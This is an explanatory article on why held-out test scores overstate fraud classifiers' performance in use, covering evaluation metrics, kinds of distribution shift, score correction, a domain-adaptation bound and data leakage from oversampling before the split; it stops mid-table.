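# Distribution shift in fraud classifiers: why held-out tests can overstate performance in use

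## What a held-out score says about a fraud classifier

A fraud classifier is a statistical model that estimates how likely it is that a payment, an insurance claim or a new customer is fraudulent. Banks, card companies and insurers train these models on past cases whose outcomes they know. They keep some of those cases out of training and score the finished model on this held-out test set. If the classifier catches three quarters of the frauds in the set, its owners expect it to catch about three quarters of the frauds in deployment, when it scores live cases whose outcomes nobody knows yet.

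That expectation is often too optimistic. A common reason is distribution shift, any difference between training and deployment in the joint distribution of inputs and labels. The mix of cases can change, the share of frauds can change, or cases that look the same can become more or less likely to be fraud. Fraud classifiers are especially exposed to this because some of the people generating the data are trying to evade them. Fraud is rare, but the sums are large. The European Banking Authority (2025) put payment fraud in the European Economic Area at €4.2 billion in 2024, about 0.002% of the value of all transactions.

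### One payment through the system

Suppose a thief uses a stolen card number to buy a phone online. In *Credit Card Fraud Detection*, Dal Pozzolo, Boracchi and colleagues (2017) describe five layers of control for such purchases, based on their industrial partner's system. The first layer routinely checks the card's status, balance and spending limit. The second is a set of blocking rules that investigators write by hand to deny the most obvious frauds within milliseconds. For example, a rule might refuse any internet payment to an unsecured website. The phone purchase passes both layers, so the system authorises it.

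Detection continues after that. The system adds context to the record, such as the cardholder's average spending and the place of the previous purchase. A further set of handwritten rules then scores the enriched record. In an example from the Fraud Detection Handbook's *Credit card fraud detection system*, a payment gets a score of 0.95 if the card's previous payment took place on another continent less than an hour before. The fourth layer is the classifier, which has learned from labelled payments and outputs a fraud score of its own, usually between 0 and 1. A score above a chosen threshold raises an alert. Investigators, the fifth layer, phone the cardholder and mark the payment as fraudulent or genuine. (This mix of rules and machine learning is the most popular design among fraud departments, according to O'Reilly's *Fraud Prevention Evaluation and Investment*.)

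The investigator's verdict becomes the payment's label, which later training and testing treat as the true answer. But investigators can check only a few alerts a day. If the phone purchase raises no alert, its label depends on the cardholder, who may notice it on a statement and dispute it. If she does not dispute it within some period, perhaps a month, the company labels it genuine. Most "genuine" labels therefore mean only that nobody disputed the payment. Payments refused by the blocking rules never reach the classifier, so the developers cannot learn from them how it would have handled them.

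### Training, validation and test data

*Model Evaluation, Model Selection, and Algorithm Selection in Machine Learning* (2018) describes the basic procedure, in which the developer fits a model to the training data, uses it to predict the labels of the test data, and counts the wrong predictions. In the simplest version, the developer assigns cases to the two sets at random, regardless of date.

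The test cases have to be new to the model because a flexible model can memorise its training data. The Fraud Detection Handbook's *Threshold-free metrics* gives an example using decision trees, models that sort payments through a branching series of questions. One tree, trained on a week of simulated card payments, could grow without limit. It split the payments until every final branch held only frauds or only genuine payments, so it made no errors on its training data. It made many errors on payments from two weeks later, and by one measure (described below) it did much worse than a tree limited to two questions in a row.

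Developers compare models and choose thresholds on validation data and keep the test set for a single final score, because a developer who tries twenty models on the test set and reports the best will tend to report one that scored well partly by luck. In practice, the harm from reusing a test set seems modest. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* examined more than a hundred competitions on the Kaggle website, in which entrants repeatedly checked their progress against one held-out set before a second, used only once, decided the result. The two rankings gave little evidence of substantial overfitting. This finding does not show whether cases that arise after the competition resemble either set.

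### Counting hits and false alarms

Take a test set of 100,000 payments, of which 200 (0.2%) are frauds. This is close to the rate in the public card dataset that researchers use most. A classifier at some fixed threshold produces these counts, which make up its confusion matrix:

| | Fraud | Genuine | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 150 | 250 | 400 |
| Not flagged | 50 | 99,550 | 99,600 |
| Total | 200 | 99,800 | 100,000 |

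Four measures follow from the table:

- Recall is the share of frauds that the classifier flags: 150/200 = 75%.
- Precision is the share of flagged cases that are frauds: 150/400 = 37.5%.
- The false-positive rate is the share of genuine cases that the classifier flags: 250/99,800 = 0.25%.
- F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, 2 × 0.375 × 0.75 / (0.375 + 0.75) = 0.50. It is low whenever either of the two is low.

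The classifier's accuracy, the share of all cases it gets right, is 99.7%. A model that flags nothing would miss every fraud but score 99.8%. Fraud teams ignore accuracy because, at this fraud rate, the useless model scores higher.

At a million payments a day, a false-positive rate of 0.25% produces about 2,500 false alarms daily. The Fraud Detection Handbook estimates that investigators can check closer to 0.1% of payments than 1%, so any false-positive rate above 0.1% produces more alerts than they can handle.

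All four measures depend on the threshold. Two others summarise performance over every possible threshold. One is AUC, the probability that a random fraud scores above a random genuine case. The Fraud Detection Handbook's *Threshold-based metrics* gives a toy example with ten payments. The two frauds score 0.9 and 0.35; the eight genuine payments score 0.45, 0.4, 0.2, 0.2, 0.2, 0.1, 0.1 and 0. The first fraud scores above all eight genuine payments and the second above six. The fraud therefore scores higher in 14 of the 16 possible pairs, which gives an AUC of 0.875, compared with 0.5 for guessing.

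Average precision is the area under the curve of precision against recall. Going down the ranking, one adds up the precision at each point where recall rises, weighted by the size of the rise:

$$AP = \sum_n (R_n - R_{n-1})\,P_n$$

Here the highest-ranked payment is a fraud, so recall reaches 0.5 at a precision of 1. The second fraud is ranked fourth, so recall reaches 1 at a precision of 2/4. Average precision is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75. A random ranking has an average precision of roughly the fraud rate, which is 0.2 in the toy example and 0.002 in the table above.

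AUC and average precision can disagree about which model is better. In the handbook's experiment, the unlimited tree had a higher AUC than the two-question tree (0.788 against 0.763) but a lower average precision (0.309 against 0.496). AUC gives weight to the whole range of false-positive rates, nearly all of which are too high for any fraud team to handle. The held-out score therefore depends on the choice of metric, even before any distribution shift.

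### The inference and its five premises

"It caught 75% of the frauds in the test set, so it will catch about 75% in deployment" is an argument with unstated premises. Written out, they are:

1. Live cases come from the same distribution as the test cases.
2. Nothing about the test cases leaked into training. If payments from one stolen card sit on both sides of the split, for instance, the classifier may only have to recognise the card.
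3. The test labels are correct and cover all kinds of case. Suppose that another 50 frauds, which neither the classifier nor any cardholder noticed, hide among the 99,550 payments in the table. True recall is then 150/250, or 60%.
4. Using the classifier does not change the cases. Thieves whose purchases fail may try something else.
5. The metric means the same at the live fraud rate.

The premises overlap. A failure of premise 4 is one way for premise 1 to fail, and premise 5 would follow from premise 1 if that held exactly. It deserves its own line because the metrics differ in what they can survive. Recall, the false-positive rate and AUC each look at frauds and genuine cases separately, so a change in the fraud rate alone leaves them where they were. Precision mixes the two groups. With fraud rate π, recall r and false-positive rate f,

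$$\text{precision} = \frac{\pi r}{\pi r + (1-\pi) f}$$

Fraud made up 0.015% of card transactions by number in the first half of 2023, according to official European figures reported by the payments news site The Paypers. At that rate, 100,000 payments would include 15 frauds. The classifier in the table would catch about 11 of them and still flag about 250 genuine payments. Its precision would drop from 37.5% to about 4%, with no change in its ability to tell a fraud from a genuine payment. F1 and average precision also depend on the fraud rate.

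### Why the estimate works, and how noisy it is

When the premises hold, the inference is very good for any kind of model. For a fixed classifier, let r be the chance that it flags a fraud drawn at random from the live stream. Under the premises, each of the n frauds in the test set is a draw from that same stream (premise 1), the classifier has had no chance to adapt to them (premise 2), and they really are frauds, with no type missing (premise 3). The number it flags then behaves like the number of heads in n tosses of a coin that lands heads with probability r. That number averages nr, so the measured recall averages r. The measured recall is therefore an unbiased estimate of r, meaning that it has no tendency to come out too high or too low, however few frauds there are.

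Measures that divide one uncertain total by another can be slightly off in small samples, though the error shrinks as the test set grows. In *Value Detection Rate*, Dervovic, Amiri and Cashmore (2023) prove this for a measure that JP Morgan and others in the industry use, the share of fraudulent money, rather than of fraudulent payments, that inspection catches. Their proof assumes the textbook form of premise 1, that all transactions are independent draws from one distribution. They also note that practitioners usually test on the period just after the training period because that assumption may be false.

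Unbiased does not mean precise. The standard error of measured recall is √(r(1−r)/n), where n counts only the frauds. For a true recall of 75%:

| Frauds in test set | 95% margin on recall | Payments needed at a 0.2% fraud rate | Payments needed at 0.015% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | ±12 points | 25,000 | 330,000 |
| 200 | ±6 points | 100,000 | 1.3 million |
| 1,000 | ±2.7 points | 500,000 | 6.7 million |
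| 5,000 | ±1.2 points | 2.5 million | 33 million |

The test set in the Fraud Detection Handbook's *Baseline fraud detection system* looks ample at 58,264 payments. It contains 385 frauds, which gives a margin of just over four points. With 200 frauds, a new model that lifts recall from 75% to 79% has caught eight more of them. (If both models face the same test set, luck affects them partly in common and the comparison is somewhat sharper than the table suggests.)

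Real margins are probably wider, because frauds come in clusters. A thief tends to use a stolen card several times, and those payments are similar. If 200 frauds came from 60 cards, and the classifier caught or missed each card's payments together, the effective sample size would be closer to 60 than 200 and the margin would be about 11 points.

A drop in score from 75% to 70% in the first month of use may be due to chance alone. Collecting more test cases solves that problem, but it doesn't help if the test payments come from a different distribution than the payments the classifier handles in use. In that case, even ten million test payments would only give a very precise estimate of performance on the wrong distribution.

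### Hand's argument and the replies

An early statement of the problem came from credit scoring, the prediction of who will fail to repay a loan. In *Classifier Technology and the Illusion of Progress*, Hand (2006) argued that much of the reported progress in classifiers might vanish in use. According to Hand, simple models already achieve most of the possible improvement over guessing. On ten randomly chosen datasets, linear discriminant analysis, a method from the 1930s that separates two groups by a weighted sum of their features, achieved between 85% and 100% of the best published method's improvement over guessing. The small gains from newer methods come from fine details of the training data, which are the least likely to persist when the population changes.

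Hand compared a linear model with a decision tree using data on 92,258 personal loans that a major UK bank made between 1993 and 1997. He trained both on every second customer among the first 5,000, then tested them on the customers in between and on later ones up to the 60,000th. The test on the early customers was an ordinary held-out test, with different people from the same period, and the tree did better. Its lead began to fade at around the 40,000th customer. However, the loans ran for 24 months, and the bank could not have had a fair set of labels for the first 5,000 customers until the last of their loans had ended. By then it would have been considering roughly its 40,000th customer, so the tree was better mainly in the period before anyone could have built it.

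This evidence comes from one bank and one pair of models, and most of the borrowers were not trying to deceive anyone. Fraud labels also arrive in weeks rather than years, which shortens the gap. Still, the held-out comparison, though accurate for the period it covered, was almost useless for the decision the bank faced.

Hand also challenged premise 3. A lender never learns whether the applicants it rejected would have repaid, so its labelled cases don't represent everyone who applies. Labels can also be wrong. If a share δ of each class carries the other class's label, a case with a true fraud probability p appears to have probability (1−δ)p + δ(1−p). With 1% of labels wrong, a 1% fraud probability appears to be about 2%. This doesn't change decisions when the threshold is 50%, but fraud classifiers seldom use that threshold.

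Four respondents replied in the same issue of *Statistical Science*. Friedman (2006), in *Comment*, accepted most of Hand's premises but rejected the conclusion. On one of Hand's ten datasets, the linear method had an error rate of 8.3%, compared with 1.4% for the best method. Hand counted this as 91% of the achievable gain, but Friedman pointed out that the linear method made nearly six times as many errors and that costs depend on the number of errors. Friedman also saw no reason why older methods should resist drift better, since developers who expect change can set modern methods to fit the training data less closely. However, Friedman agreed with Hand that when populations drift, the standard ways of choosing a model on held-out data give overly optimistic results and favour models that fit past data too closely.

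Hand (2006), in *Rejoinder*, attributed part of his disagreement with Friedman to their different experience. Friedman had in mind scientific and engineering problems, where the underlying laws do not change, while Hand was thinking of credit scoring and fraud detection. That seems right, and it means Friedman's defence of newer methods is weakest for fraud detection. It does not show that simple models are the answer, because nobody can tell how simple a model should be without knowing how much change to expect. Hand more or less conceded this.

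Two of the replies drew on experience from practice. Gayler (2006), a credit-scoring practitioner, reported in *Comment* that the oldest data behind a model were commonly three years old when a lender began using it, and that the model might then run for another three years or more. Stine (2006), in *Comment*, complained that Hand had offered too few real cases of complex models failing, and added one. Stine had helped to build a model that predicted which job applicants would succeed. It passed the usual validation but disappointed in use. The outcomes had taken two years to come in, and by then the economy and the applicants had changed. The company had also rearranged its application form to emphasise the questions that the model relied on, so the answers probably no longer measured the same things. Premises 1 and 4 had both failed, and it would be hard to tell afterwards which had caused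 the poor results.

Holte (2006), in *Elaboration on Two Points*, offered the most constructive objection, which is that some unknowns are manageable. If developers cannot predict the live fraud rate or the relative cost of misses and false alarms, they can plot each classifier's expected cost across every combination of the two and see where one becomes better than another. This largely repairs premise 5. The method works only if new frauds still look like the old frauds and new genuine cases like the old genuine cases. Holte knew of no comparable method for changes within either group.

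## Three kinds of shift and how to tell them apart

Holte's method can handle prior shift, the kind in which only the fraud rate changes. The other two standard kinds are covariate shift and concept drift, and each of the three makes different parts of a held-out score unreliable.

### Two ways to write one distribution

Let x stand for everything the classifier sees about a payment, such as the amount, the shop and the time, and let y be its label, fraud or genuine. The joint distribution p(x, y) gives the frequency of every combination of the two. There are two ways to write it:

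$$p(x,y) = p(x)\,p(y\mid x) = p(y)\,p(x\mid y)$$

The first multiplies how common payments of a given description are by the chance that such a payment has the label y. The second multiplies how common the label is by how common the description is among cases with that label. The definitions follow from these factors:

- Covariate shift: p(x) changes and p(y|x) stays the same.
- Prior shift: p(y) changes and p(x|y) stays the same.
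- Concept drift: p(y|x) changes.

Take the earlier example of a classifier that flagged 400 of 100,000 payments, and suppose it uses a single feature. It flags every payment that looks unusual for the cardholder and passes every ordinary one. These invented counts show one shift of each kind:

| | Before | Covariate shift: unusual payments double | Prior shift: frauds double | Concept drift: 100 frauds now look ordinary |
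|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unusual payments (fraud / genuine) | 150 / 250 | 300 / 500 | 300 / 250 | 50 / 250 |
| Ordinary payments (fraud / genuine) | 50 / 99,550 | 50 / 99,150 | 100 / 99,350 | 150 / 99,550 |
| Chance that an unusual payment is fraud (= precision) | 37.5% | 37.5% | 54.5% | 16.7% |
| Recall | 75% | 86% | 75% | 25% |
| False-positive rate | 0.25% | 0.50% | 0.25% | 0.25% |

Under covariate shift, the probabilities stay accurate, but recall and the false-positive rate change because the mix of payments has changed. Under prior shift, recall and the false-positive rate stay the same, but precision changes. In the last column, recall falls by two thirds, and no analysis of the old test set could have predicted that drop.

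A classifier that had learned p(y|x) perfectly would need no retraining after a covariate shift. Real classifiers learn it badly where training cases are scarce. González, Moreo and Sebastiani (2023) point out in *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* that performance drops if such cases become common in deployment.

Prior shift can change p(y|x) too: doubling the number of frauds raised the chance that an unusual payment is fraud from 37.5% to 54.5%. Taken literally, then, the definitions make nearly every prior shift a concept drift as well. The term "concept drift" is more useful when kept for changes in p(y|x) that a new fraud rate can't explain by itself.

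Published definitions also differ, so two papers that report "concept drift" may be describing different things. In *A unifying view on dataset shift in classification*, Moreno-Torres, Raeder and colleagues (2012) found authors using one name for different ideas, and one paper that gave two incompatible definitions of covariate shift. Their definition of concept drift is narrower than the one above because it requires p(x), or in some problems p(y), to stay the same. Lucas and Jurgovsky's (2020) survey of the card-fraud field, *Credit card fraud detection using machine learning*, defines prior shift as a change in p(y) with p(y|x) fixed. But if p(y|x) is fixed, the fraud rate can change only because p(x) has changed, so this definition describes a covariate shift.

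Researchers also disagree about causes. Moreno-Torres and colleagues allow prior shift only where the label causes the features, as a disease causes symptoms. They put card fraud in the opposite group because the user's behaviour determines whether there is fraud. Read strictly, that rules out prior shift in card fraud, which seems wrong for stolen cards, where the theft comes first and explains why the purchase looks the way it does. *Fisher consistency for prior probability shift* (2017) recommends assuming prior shift in this situation, where class membership causes the features. An inflated insurance claim fits the opposite group better, because the amount claimed is part of what makes it fraudulent. The definitions in terms of probabilities apply whichever way the causation runs.

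### Four hard cases

In December people spend more, often in shops they don't normally use. This seasonal change usually isn't covariate shift when fraud strategies stay the same, although Lucas and Jurgovsky give it as an example. Suppose that 150 of 400 unusual payments are normally frauds. In December, 400 genuine payments that would otherwise have looked ordinary also look unusual, while the frauds don't change. Now 150 of 800 unusual payments are frauds, so the chance that an unusual payment is fraudulent has fallen from 37.5% to about 19%. This would be covariate shift only if frauds increased in proportion to genuine payments of the same description.

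The kind of shift depends on which features the classifier has. If the month is one of them, and each December resembles the last, an unusual December payment carries the same 19% chance of fraud every year. The live stream in December then differs from a year of training data only in its share of December payments, which is covariate shift. Without the month, a model trained on the whole year would learn a chance of about 35% for unusual payments (assuming equal monthly volumes), which would be too high every December. Tasche (2023) shows in *Invariance assumptions for class distribution estimation* that covariate shift in the full set of features is certain to carry over to a reduced set, whatever the new distribution, only if the reduced set keeps all the information about the label. A team that drops features for speed or privacy can therefore turn covariate shift into concept drift.

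In the second case, shown in the last column of the table, fraudsters imitate ordinary purchases. This is concept drift, and it is barely visible in the inputs because the share of unusual payments falls only from 0.40% to 0.30%. If fraudsters added these frauds to the old ones instead of replacing any, that share would hardly change.

A new fraud method can also produce payments unlike any in the training data, for example through a payment channel that did not exist before. The training distribution does not define p(y|x) for those payments, so it cannot be compared with p(y|x) in deployment. Tasche excludes such cases by assuming that every combination of features and label that can occur in deployment could also occur in training. The classifier will still score these payments, but only by extrapolation.

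Now suppose a law widens the definition of fraud to include payments that swindlers trick customers into making, and that 100 ordinary-looking payments qualify. The payments themselves don't change, so p(x) stays the same. The fraud rate rises from 0.2% to 0.3%, and recall drops from 75% to 50% because the classifier now misses 150 of 300 frauds. This is concept drift even on the narrow definition. Dive into Deep Learning's *Environment and Distribution Shift* uses "concept shift" for this kind of change in what the labels mean. An analyst who saw only the higher fraud rate might diagnose prior shift and expect recall to stay at 75%.

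In the last case, a type of fraud disappears. Of the original 200 frauds, 120 used counterfeit cards and 80 were online. The classifier caught 114 of the counterfeit-card frauds (95%) and 36 of the online frauds (45%), so its overall recall was 75%. If better cards end counterfeiting, overall recall falls to 45%, even though the classifier detects online fraud as well as before.

The fraud rate has changed here, but this isn't prior shift, because the average fraud now looks different. It would be prior shift if the two types of fraud had separate class labels. González and colleagues make this point about hidden subclasses in general, and call such changes "local covariate shift". They use this name because they assume that p(y|x) hardly changes, though they allow for exceptions in extreme cases. The disappearance of a fraud type is surely one of those, because a payment that looks like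 counterfeiting is now almost certainly genuine. It is useful for a fraud team to report recall separately for each type, so that anyone who later learns the new proportions can work out the new overall recall.

### Why unlabelled data cannot settle the question

Some changes are both prior shift and covariate shift. Suppose every fraud is for more than €900 and every genuine payment is for less than €500. If the number of frauds doubles but the amounts within each group are distributed as before, this is prior shift. It is also covariate shift, because the mix of amounts has changed while the chance of fraud given the amount is still either 0 or 1. Dive into Deep Learning notes the same overlap wherever the features fully determine the label. González and colleagues describe a similar case and remove the ambiguity by requiring covariate shift to change p(x|y) as well. Real frauds seldom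 separate this cleanly from genuine payments.

The more serious difficulty is that a team sees live payments before it sees their labels. Suppose the live stream contains 800 unusual payments per 100,000, up from 400. At least three explanations fit:

| Explanation | Frauds among the 800 | Frauds in all 100,000 | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genuine customers shop differently, frauds unchanged (concept drift) | 150 (19%) | 200 | 75% |
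| More unusual payments, same chance of fraud in each (covariate shift) | 300 (37.5%) | 350 | 86% |
| More frauds, each group looks as before (prior shift) | 551 (69%) | 735 | 75% |

The first and last rows differ more than threefold in the number of frauds. The general reason, as Tasche states, is that many joint distributions of features and labels share the same p(x), so even a very precise measurement of p(x) can't tell them apart. Ten million more unlabelled payments would therefore not rule out any of the three rows.

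With richer features, unlabelled data can sometimes rule out prior shift. Under prior shift, the live p(x) must be a mixture of the old fraud and genuine distributions in new proportions, and a team can check whether it is. But a match does not establish prior shift, because covariate shift can produce the same p(x).

A few labels would show which shift had occurred in this example. If investigators phoned the cardholders behind 100 randomly chosen unusual payments, they would expect to find about 19, 38 or 69 frauds, depending on the shift. Imitators hide among the ordinary payments, and checking those would take far more calls because only one in 2,000 is a fraud to begin with.

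### What a new fraud rate does to precision

Prior shift is the easiest of the three to handle because recall r and the false-positive rate f are the same in live use as in the old data. Flagged frauds make up a share rπ of all live payments and flagged genuine payments make up f(1−π), so precision is rπ/(rπ + f(1−π)), as given earlier.

A classifier with recall r = 0.9 and false positive rate f = 0.01 has a precision of 0.45/0.455 = 98.9% on a test set that is half fraud. At a fraud rate of 0.2%, its precision is 0.0018/0.01178 = 15.3%. F1 falls from 0.94 to 0.26, while AUC stays the same.

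Writing precision as odds, the ratio of true alerts to false ones, separates the classifier's part from that of the fraud rate:

$$\frac{\text{precision}}{1-\text{precision}} = \frac{r}{f}\times\frac{\pi}{1-\pi}$$

The ratio r/f is 90 in both settings. On the balanced set, the odds of fraud are 1 to 1, so there are 90 true alerts for each false one. At a fraud rate of 0.2%, the odds are 1 to 499, so false alerts outnumber true ones by more than five to one. To restore 98.9% precision with the same recall, the classifier would need a false-positive rate of 0.002%, or one false alert in every 50,000 genuine payments.

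Balanced test sets often arise by accident. Developers discard most of the genuine payments to help a model learn about the rare frauds, and if they do this before setting aside the test cases, the test set ends up balanced too.

The formula assumes that r and f stay constant. In the counterfeiting example, an analyst who knew that the frauds had fallen to 80 but kept the old recall of 75% would predict a precision of 19%, when the true figure is 13%. González and colleagues concede that an unchanging p(x|y) is hard to achieve or verify in practice.

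### Correcting the scores

Discarding genuine cases also distorts the fraud scores, and this distortion has an exact remedy. Suppose the developers keep every fraud and a random share β of the genuine payments. Consider payments of one particular description, whose true chance of fraud is p. Out of every N of them, pN frauds and β(1−p)N genuine payments remain in the training data. A model that learns perfectly from what remains will therefore output the score

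$$s = \frac{p}{p+\beta(1-p)}$$

Multiplying out gives sp + βs(1−p) = p. Collecting the terms in p gives βs = p(βs − s + 1), and so

$$p = \frac{\beta s}{\beta s - s + 1}$$

*When is Undersampling Effective in Unbalanced Classification Tasks?* (Dal Pozzolo, Caelen and Bontempi) derives this correction, with fraud detection as a motivating example. The correction can be large. Balancing a dataset with a 0.2% fraud rate means keeping about one genuine payment in 500. A score of 0.5 from the resulting model then corresponds to a 0.2% chance of fraud, and a score of 0.9 to a 1.8% chance. A payment needs a score of 0.998 to have an even chance of being fraud.

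The correction never changes which of two payments scores higher, but the loss of training data can. According to Dal Pozzolo and colleagues, undersampling widens the gaps between low probabilities by a factor of up to 1/β, which makes them easier to rank, but it also leaves fewer cases to learn from, which makes each estimate noisier. The ranking of similar payments improves where the gaps grow by a larger factor than the standard deviation of the estimates. In one simulation with 5% positive cases, 89% of test points met that condition after full balancing. For those points, the rank correlation between estimated and true probabilities rose from 0.30 to 0.75. In a second simulation, with 25% positive cases, the ranking got slightly worse for the points that did not meet the condition.

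The analytic correction depends on discarding genuine payments at random, so that those kept resemble those removed. SMOTE, a popular alternative, creates artificial frauds at points between real ones. This changes what frauds look like, and Liu (2026) reports in *The Hidden Cost of Resampling* that the analytic correction fails for SMOTE. Liu tested several methods on five public datasets, none of them about payment fraud, and measured the average gap between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies. Undersampling widened the gap from 0.05 to 0.19, while SMOTE widened it only to 0.06. AUC moved by less than 0.02 for both methods, so a team watching AUC would have missed the wider gap. Refitting the SMOTE model's scores on a separate labelled sample reduced its gap to about 0.02.

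On the most unbalanced of these datasets, with 70 negatives for each positive, undersampling widened the gap from 0.008 to 0.395. Liu attributes this mainly to the small training set of about 50 cases, because a second balanced sample of the same size did equally badly. This is a weak control because the second sample was also balanced, and training at a 50% positive rate would by itself push the average score far above the true rate of 1.4%.

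If the fraud rate changes in the world, a similar correction applies. Bayes' rule gives the odds that a payment is fraudulent as

$$\frac{p(\text{fraud}\mid x)}{p(\text{genuine}\mid x)} = \frac{\pi}{1-\pi}\times\frac{p(x\mid\text{fraud})}{p(x\mid\text{genuine})}$$

Under prior shift the last ratio stays the same. When the fraud rate goes from π to π′, the new odds are therefore

$$\text{new odds} = \text{old odds}\times\frac{\pi'/(1-\pi')}{\pi/(1-\pi)}$$

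If the rate falls from 0.2% to 0.015%, the multiplier is 0.075, and a payment that used to have a 50% chance of being fraud now has a 7% chance. The undersampling correction is the same rule with β as the multiplier.

In *Adjusting the Outputs of a Classifier to New a Priori Probabilities*, Saerens, Latinne and Decaestecker give the rule for any number of classes and a way to estimate the new rate when it is unknown. The method starts from the old rate, corrects all the live scores, takes their average as the new rate, and repeats until the estimate stops changing. They tested it on artificial data with a neural network trained on equal numbers from each class. When the true rate in the test data was 10%, the method estimated 14.7%. Accuracy rose from 90.1% to 93.6%, close to the 94.0% that the true rate would have given.

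An error of nearly five percentage points did little harm there, but it would be several times the rate of card fraud, which makes up a fraction of one percent of payments. The procedure also assumes prior shift. For the 800 unusual payments in the earlier example, it would estimate 735 frauds whatever had caused the increase, even though the true number was 200 if the cause was holiday shopping.

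### How an unchanged AUC can hide a bad threshold

A fraud team uses a threshold to decide when to act, but AUC can't show where that threshold should be because it depends only on the order of the scores. Roberts, Hazan and colleagues (2023) explain in *The curious case of the test set AUROC* that any transformation that preserves this order leaves AUC unchanged, however far the scores move.

In the earlier toy example, the two frauds scored 0.9 and 0.35, and the highest-scoring genuine payments scored 0.45 and 0.4. A threshold of 0.3 catches both frauds and raises two false alarms. Suppose a change in how the bank computes some feature halves every score. AUC is still 0.875, but the frauds now score 0.45 and 0.175, so the same threshold misses one of them and recall drops from 100% to 50%.

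A threshold can also become wrong when the scores haven't changed. Suppose checking an alert costs €5 and missing a fraud costs €100, so a check is worthwhile if the chance of fraud is above 5%. If the fraud rate then falls from 0.2% to 0.015%, an uncorrected score of 5% means a chance of only about 0.4%, and checking is now worthwhile only for payments that score above 41% on the old scale. If the team keeps the old threshold, most of its checks will cost more than they save, even though recall and the false-positive rate will still match the held-out test.

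Roberts and colleagues propose comparing recall and the false-positive rate between datasets at each threshold, in addition to AUC. This would reveal the halved scores but not the second problem, which changes neither rate. To detect that problem, a team also needs to track precision or the fraud rate.

### The Ben-David bound

Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A Theory of Learning from Different Domains*, proved a limit on how badly a classifier can do in a new domain, without assuming any particular kind of shift. Let S be the training domain, T the new one, and ε the error rate, the share of all cases that a classifier gets wrong. For any classifier h in a family H, such as all decision trees up to a certain size,

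$$\varepsilon_T(h) \le \varepsilon_S(h) + D(S,T) + \lambda$$

$$D(S,T) = \sup_{h,h'\in H}\left|\Pr_S[h(x)\neq h'(x)] - \Pr_T[h(x)\neq h'(x)]\right|$$

$$\lambda = \min_{h'\in H}\left[\varepsilon_S(h') + \varepsilon_T(h')\right]$$

In words, the error in the new domain is at most the error in the old one, plus a measure of how different the inputs are, plus the smallest combined error that any single classifier in the family could achieve across both domains. D is the largest change, between the two domains, in how often two classifiers from the family disagree. (The paper writes it as half of a quantity called the HΔH-divergence.)

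To prove the bound, let h* be the classifier that achieves λ. Whenever h is wrong on a case in T, either h* is wrong too or the two disagree, so ε_T(h) is at most ε_T(h*) plus their rate of disagreement in T. That rate is at most D plus their rate of disagreement in S. In S, they can disagree only where at least one is wrong, so their rate of disagreement there is at most ε_S(h) + ε_S(h*). Combining these inequalities gives the bound.

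A team can estimate the first term from its held-out test set. It can estimate the second from unlabelled payments in both domains, because whether two classifiers disagree about a payment does not depend on the payment's label. The last term contains ε_T, the error in the new domain, which the team cannot measure without labels from that domain. In the example of the widened law, the payments are identical before and after, so D is zero and ε_S is unchanged. All of the harm is in λ, which rises from 0.4% to 0.5% for the one-feature classifiers.

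Authors who apply the bound often assume that λ is small because some classifier would do well in both domains. In fraud detection λ is nearly always small, but knowing this is nearly useless. A classifier that flags nothing is wrong only on the frauds, so if the family includes it, λ can't exceed the sum of the two fraud rates. The example classifier has an error rate of 0.3%. If D were one percentage point, the bound would allow a live error of more than 1.3%, over six times the error from flagging nothing. The bound could be restated for frauds alone, to limit the share of live frauds missed. But D would then compare old frauds with new ones, and the team would need labels to measure that term as well.

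## Leakage: test cases that resemble the training cases too closely

Leakage can make a held-out score too high even when nothing has shifted. It occurs when training or the features contain information that would not be available at the moment of decision. If fraud stopped changing and a bank scored new payments from the same distribution, a held-out score inflated by leakage would still overstate the classifier's performance on them, while a sound score would match it apart from chance.

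Leakage and drift look alike after launch because both appear as a drop in performance. A team that mistakes leakage for drift will retrain on newer data, repeat the faulty test and get another score that is too high.

### Oversampling before the split

The best-documented route in card fraud starts with SMOTE, the method mentioned earlier that adds artificial frauds to the data. Chawla, Bowyer and colleagues (2002), in *SMOTE*, start from a real fraud $x_i$ and find its five nearest neighbours among the other frauds. They pick one of these at random, $x_k$, and place a new fraud on the line between the two:

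$$x_{new} = x_i + \delta\,(x_k - x_i)$$

Here δ is a random number between 0 and 1. If $x_i$ is a €100 payment at 2:00 and $x_k$ is a €140 payment at 4:00, then δ = 0.25 gives an artificial fraud of €110 at 2:30.

Oversampling does not harm the test if the developer splits the data first and oversamples only the training part. Suppose she instead oversamples everything and then assigns 20% of cases to the test set at random. Each artificial fraud has two parents, and the chance that both end up in the training set is 0.8 × 0.8 = 64%, so the other 36% of artificial frauds in the training set have at least one parent in the test set. Roy (2026), in *The Hidden Costs of 99% Accuracy*, measured about the same share in data on telephone customers who might cancel their contracts.

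The rarity of card fraud makes the problem worse. The most widely used public card dataset has 492 frauds and 284,315 genuine payments, so balancing it takes about 577 artificial frauds for each real one. On average, each real fraud in the test set has then helped generate more than 900 training cases. Half of the test set is also now fraud, and only about 100 of its roughly 57,000 frauds are real.

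### A flawed network with 99.9% recall

That dataset contains 284,807 payments that European cardholders made over two days in September 2013. In *Data Leakage and Deceptive Performance*, Hayat and Magnier (2025) examined 20 published methods, most of them tested on this dataset. By their reading, about half of these methods resampled the data before splitting it, or probably did. Hayat and Magnier don't explain how they chose the papers, and several of their verdicts are guesses from vague descriptions, so their audit can't be used to estimate an error rate for the whole field.

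Vague descriptions are common elsewhere too. *SMOTE 25 Years of Magic* (2026) reviewed 71 papers on oversampling methods. Of these, 34 reported resampling only the training data, while 36 did not specify whether they had done so. The review also cites an audit of more than 20 studies that reported near-perfect scores for predicting preterm birth. The scores fell sharply when the auditors split the data before oversampling.

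Hayat and Magnier then made the mistake on purpose. They applied SMOTE to the whole card dataset, split it, and trained a very small neural network with default settings. They also trained a network in the correct order. The last row of this table follows from their precision and recall and from the share of frauds in each test set:

| | SMOTE before split, no hidden layer | SMOTE before split, 16 hidden neurons | SMOTE after split, 32 hidden neurons |
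|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 95.8% | 99.6% | 99.8% |
| Precision | 97.6% | 99.2% | 49.1% |
| Recall | 93.9% | 99.9% | 86.7% |
| F1 | 0.958 | 0.996 | 0.627 |
| False-positive rate (derived) | 2.3% | 0.8% | 0.16% |

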